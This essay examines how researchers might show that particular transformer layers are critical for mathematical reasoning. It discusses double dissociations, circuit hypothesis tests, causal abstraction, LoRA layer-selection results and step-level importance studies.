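Nepal and colleagues have strong evidence for the first half of a double dissociation. For the second half, a reader could search their TriviaQA curves for a layer whose removal harms trivia more than removing layer 23 does, and harms mathematics less. But the differences on TriviaQA are small, and with 28 layers to choose from, such a layer might turn up by chance, so it would need to be tested again on new questions. Hinostroza and colleagues report two layers that seem to have opposite effects. Removing OLMo's layer 14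 harms mathematics far more than code, while removing Mistral's layer 23 helps mathematics and harms code. These layers belong to different models, so they don't form a double dissociation.

Critics of the method object that a double dissociation doesn't prove that there are separate modules. In the best-known demonstration, from 1995, the psychologist David Plaut analysed damage to a small neural network that pronounced words by way of their meaning and had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words. Some damage mainly affected abstract words, and other damage mainly affected concrete ones. Individual cases also varied when he removed the same amount from the same place, so it is risky to rely on one striking patient or one striking layer. A double dissociation between layers would show that they contribute differently to the two tasks, but not that one of them is a reasoning module.

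### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly carries out a task. In 2024 Claudia Shi, David Blei and colleagues developed statistical tests for three properties of an ideal circuit: it performs the task as well as the whole model, the rest of the model can't do the task without it, and it has no unnecessary parts. They tested six circuits from earlier research. The circuits built into a network by hand matched the ideal, while those found in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

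The requirement that the circuit perform as well as the whole model makes little sense for a single layer, because even a handful of layers can't be sufficient for mathematics, though they can be necessary. A Llama with only layers 15 and 18 would produce nonsense, whatever their role in reasoning.

The tests are more useful when they compare a circuit with random alternatives. A researcher could remove a candidate set of five layers from a 28-layer model and check whether this does more damage than removing most sets in a random sample of the other 98,279 possible sets of five. A single layer has only 27 alternatives, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 28. Some layer always ranks first, so this p-value is meaningless unless the researcher picked the layer beforehand, using other data.

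A comparison with random layers also has the same weakness as a ranking, because a layer can score higher than nearly all the others in a model where removing any one layer does little harm. The comparison can supplement the threshold d but not replace it. The third requirement would help check claims about groups of layers. If Shao and colleagues call 23 layers of Qwen2 the active reasoning layers, it should be possible to show that the model gets worse at mathematics when any one of the 23 is missing.

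### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher first writes the algorithm down. For the problem about 12 pens at 3 dollars and half as many notebooks at 5 dollars, the algorithm might compute the cost of the pens (36), then the cost of the notebooks (30), and then add them (66).

The researcher then runs the model on a second problem, in which the pens cost 40 dollars in total, and copies part of its hidden state into the run on the first problem. If that part represents the cost of the pens, the model should now answer 40 + 30 = 70. The share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer measures how well the algorithm describes the model.

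This definition would specify what "reasoning" means, which neither a ranking nor a threshold does. A layer would count as reasoning-critical because it supplies a particular intermediate result. A layer that adds the same vector to every token would not qualify, since swapping its output between two problems changes nothing.

What a swap reveals about a layer depends on what the researcher swaps. Swapping the whole residual stream after layer 15 shows that the cost of the pens is present by then, but any earlier layer may have computed it. To test layer 15 itself, the researcher must swap only what that layer adds. Even that might not be enough, because a layer's attention part can copy a number from one token to another without calculating anything.

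The researcher also has to propose an algorithm to test, and the model may use a different one. Even a good match may not show that the model uses the proposed algorithm. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a researcher who allows arbitrarily complicated matches between hidden states and variables can fit any algorithm to any network. Allowing only simple matches avoids this, but then the result depends on the restriction. The method is harder to apply to long solutions, because once the model has written "36", later steps can read it from the text, and changing the hidden state that produced it may have no effect.

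### For practical choices, a ranking may be enough

An engineer who can train or keep only some layers has to choose which ones, even if none qualifies as critical. A threshold that no layer meets would not help with that choice. For this purpose, a ranking should be judged by whether using it gives a better model.

Pang and colleagues, for example, trained small LoRA modules only in layers whose input and output had low similarity, and compared this with putting modules in every layer. Each figure below is an average over three tests, in percent.

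| Model | Layers trained | Mathematics | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 32.6 | 33.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | All | 51.8 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Selected | 52.2 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | All | 65.8 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Selected | 66.9 | 58.1 |

Training only the selected layers improved the models' mathematics at least as much as full LoRA did and preserved far more of their performance on commonsense questions. An engineer has good reason to use this method even though cosine similarity is a poor guide to which layers a model needs. However, training any smaller set of layers might also protect other abilities, so this comparison can't show how much of the benefit comes from the ranking.

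*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) avoids that problem by training 16 layers each time. The aim was to make a 48-layer Qwen model refuse harmful requests without losing its ability to reason. Training layers 17 to 32 balanced the two goals better than training layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40. On competition mathematics and difficult science questions, it did as well as training all the layers. The middle layers may be the best place to teach refusal, or changing them may do little harm to reasoning, which would make them less critical. The result therefore doesn't show where the model reasons. The sets also overlap, with half of the late set belonging to the middle set.

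Other practical results fit this position. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, scored each weight matrix by its share of the model's total importance for four behaviours, such as backtracking. One of the highest-scoring matrices was in the final layer's MLP, and storing only that matrix in 3 bits reduced average accuracy by 16.3 percent. Protecting the final layer's MLP during compression raised average accuracy by 6.57 percent. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Outlier Matters*, merged base and reasoning models, weighting each layer in proportion to an importance score based on unusually large activations. Their method cut answer length by 55 percent and was more accurate than earlier merging methods, but it has two other new components, so the ranking may not explain all of the improvement.

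As Yuan and colleagues argue, their relative definition is sufficient for comparing two orderings. But a ranking shown to work for one use may not work for another, because the best layers to train, to delete and to store at high precision could be three different sets.

### For the label, a threshold and a specificity test

The term "reasoning-critical" suggests that losing the layer would do severe damage, and that it would affect reasoning more than other abilities. The relative definition supports neither claim. A gradient score always ranks some layer first, so even a model with random weights, which can't solve any problems, would have reasoning-critical layers.

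With a threshold and a control task, a study can find that no layer qualifies. That would be worth knowing, since it would mean the model probably has no single layer that its reasoning especially depends on. This may well be the usual result, given Li and Subramani's finding that large components tend to be general-purpose. Explanations like the one Yuan and colleagues gave for memorising also need this stronger definition.

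The obvious objection is that d and e are arbitrary. Mishra had the same problem with attention heads, having decided in advance to count a "reasoning-specific" ranking as separate from raw importance only if a measure of their overlap fell below 0.7. The overlap was between 0.71 and 0.79, so a slightly higher cutoff would have changed part of the conclusion.

The cutoff for high blood pressure is also a convention, and patients just above it are much like those just below. It is still useful because it is widely known and open to debate. Researchers can make the choice of d and e less important by publishing the loss for every layer on every task, with error bars, so that readers can apply their own values. Fixing these values before the experiment, as Mishra did, prevents anyone from choosing them to suit the results.

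### The layer may be the wrong unit

A 32-layer model that writes a 200-token solution uses each layer at least 200 times. Layer 15 might help with a multiplication at one token and with punctuation at the next, and a single importance score averages over all these uses. The last layer's output at one token also becomes text that is fed to the first layer at the next, so early layers can work with the results of late layers from previous tokens. On this view, reasoning comes from many layers used in sequence and can't be assigned to any one of them.

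Several earlier results support the same conclusion. Researchers have found specialised neurons and directions that are much smaller than a layer, and almost every layer of Qwen3-8B mattered on competition problems.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) study the steps of a model's written reasoning rather than its layers. They look for the shortest selection of steps from which the model gets the right answer at least four times out of five. The selection must also score at least 0.8 on a scale of how likely the model would be to write it, because otherwise a single step such as "The answer is 66" would be enough. Most layer studies lack explicit thresholds like these.

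In five reasoning models, the selected steps made up 18 to 31 percent of the relevant working on average. A small classifier using the models' hidden states distinguished important steps from removable ones at least 80 percent of the time, even before the model had written what came next. The information about which steps were important was spread across layers.

This evidence has limits. Removing steps in random order left selections almost as short, at 22 to 33 percent, so many different selections may be sufficient. Steps, like layers, can be redundant. We should also expect information to be spread across layers in a residual stream. The classifier shows where that information is available but doesn't identify the layers that produced or used it.

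The strongest objection to this position is the size of the effect in Llama and Qwen. If reasoning were spread evenly over the layers, removing layer 23 shouldn't do so much more damage than removing most of its neighbours. Some layers clearly matter more than others for these problems, even if none of them does the reasoning alone.

A researcher could test layers and steps together by removing layer 23 only while the model writes certain tokens and leaving it in place for the rest of the solution. In the problem about Joy's reading, Qwen without this layer set up 120 ÷ 0.4 correctly and then got 2,400. If removing the layer only while the model writes the result caused the same error, and removing it everywhere else did no harm, the layer would be critical for calculating but not for planning. Researchers could then describe the finding by layer, kind of step and type of error, without using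 the word "reasoning".
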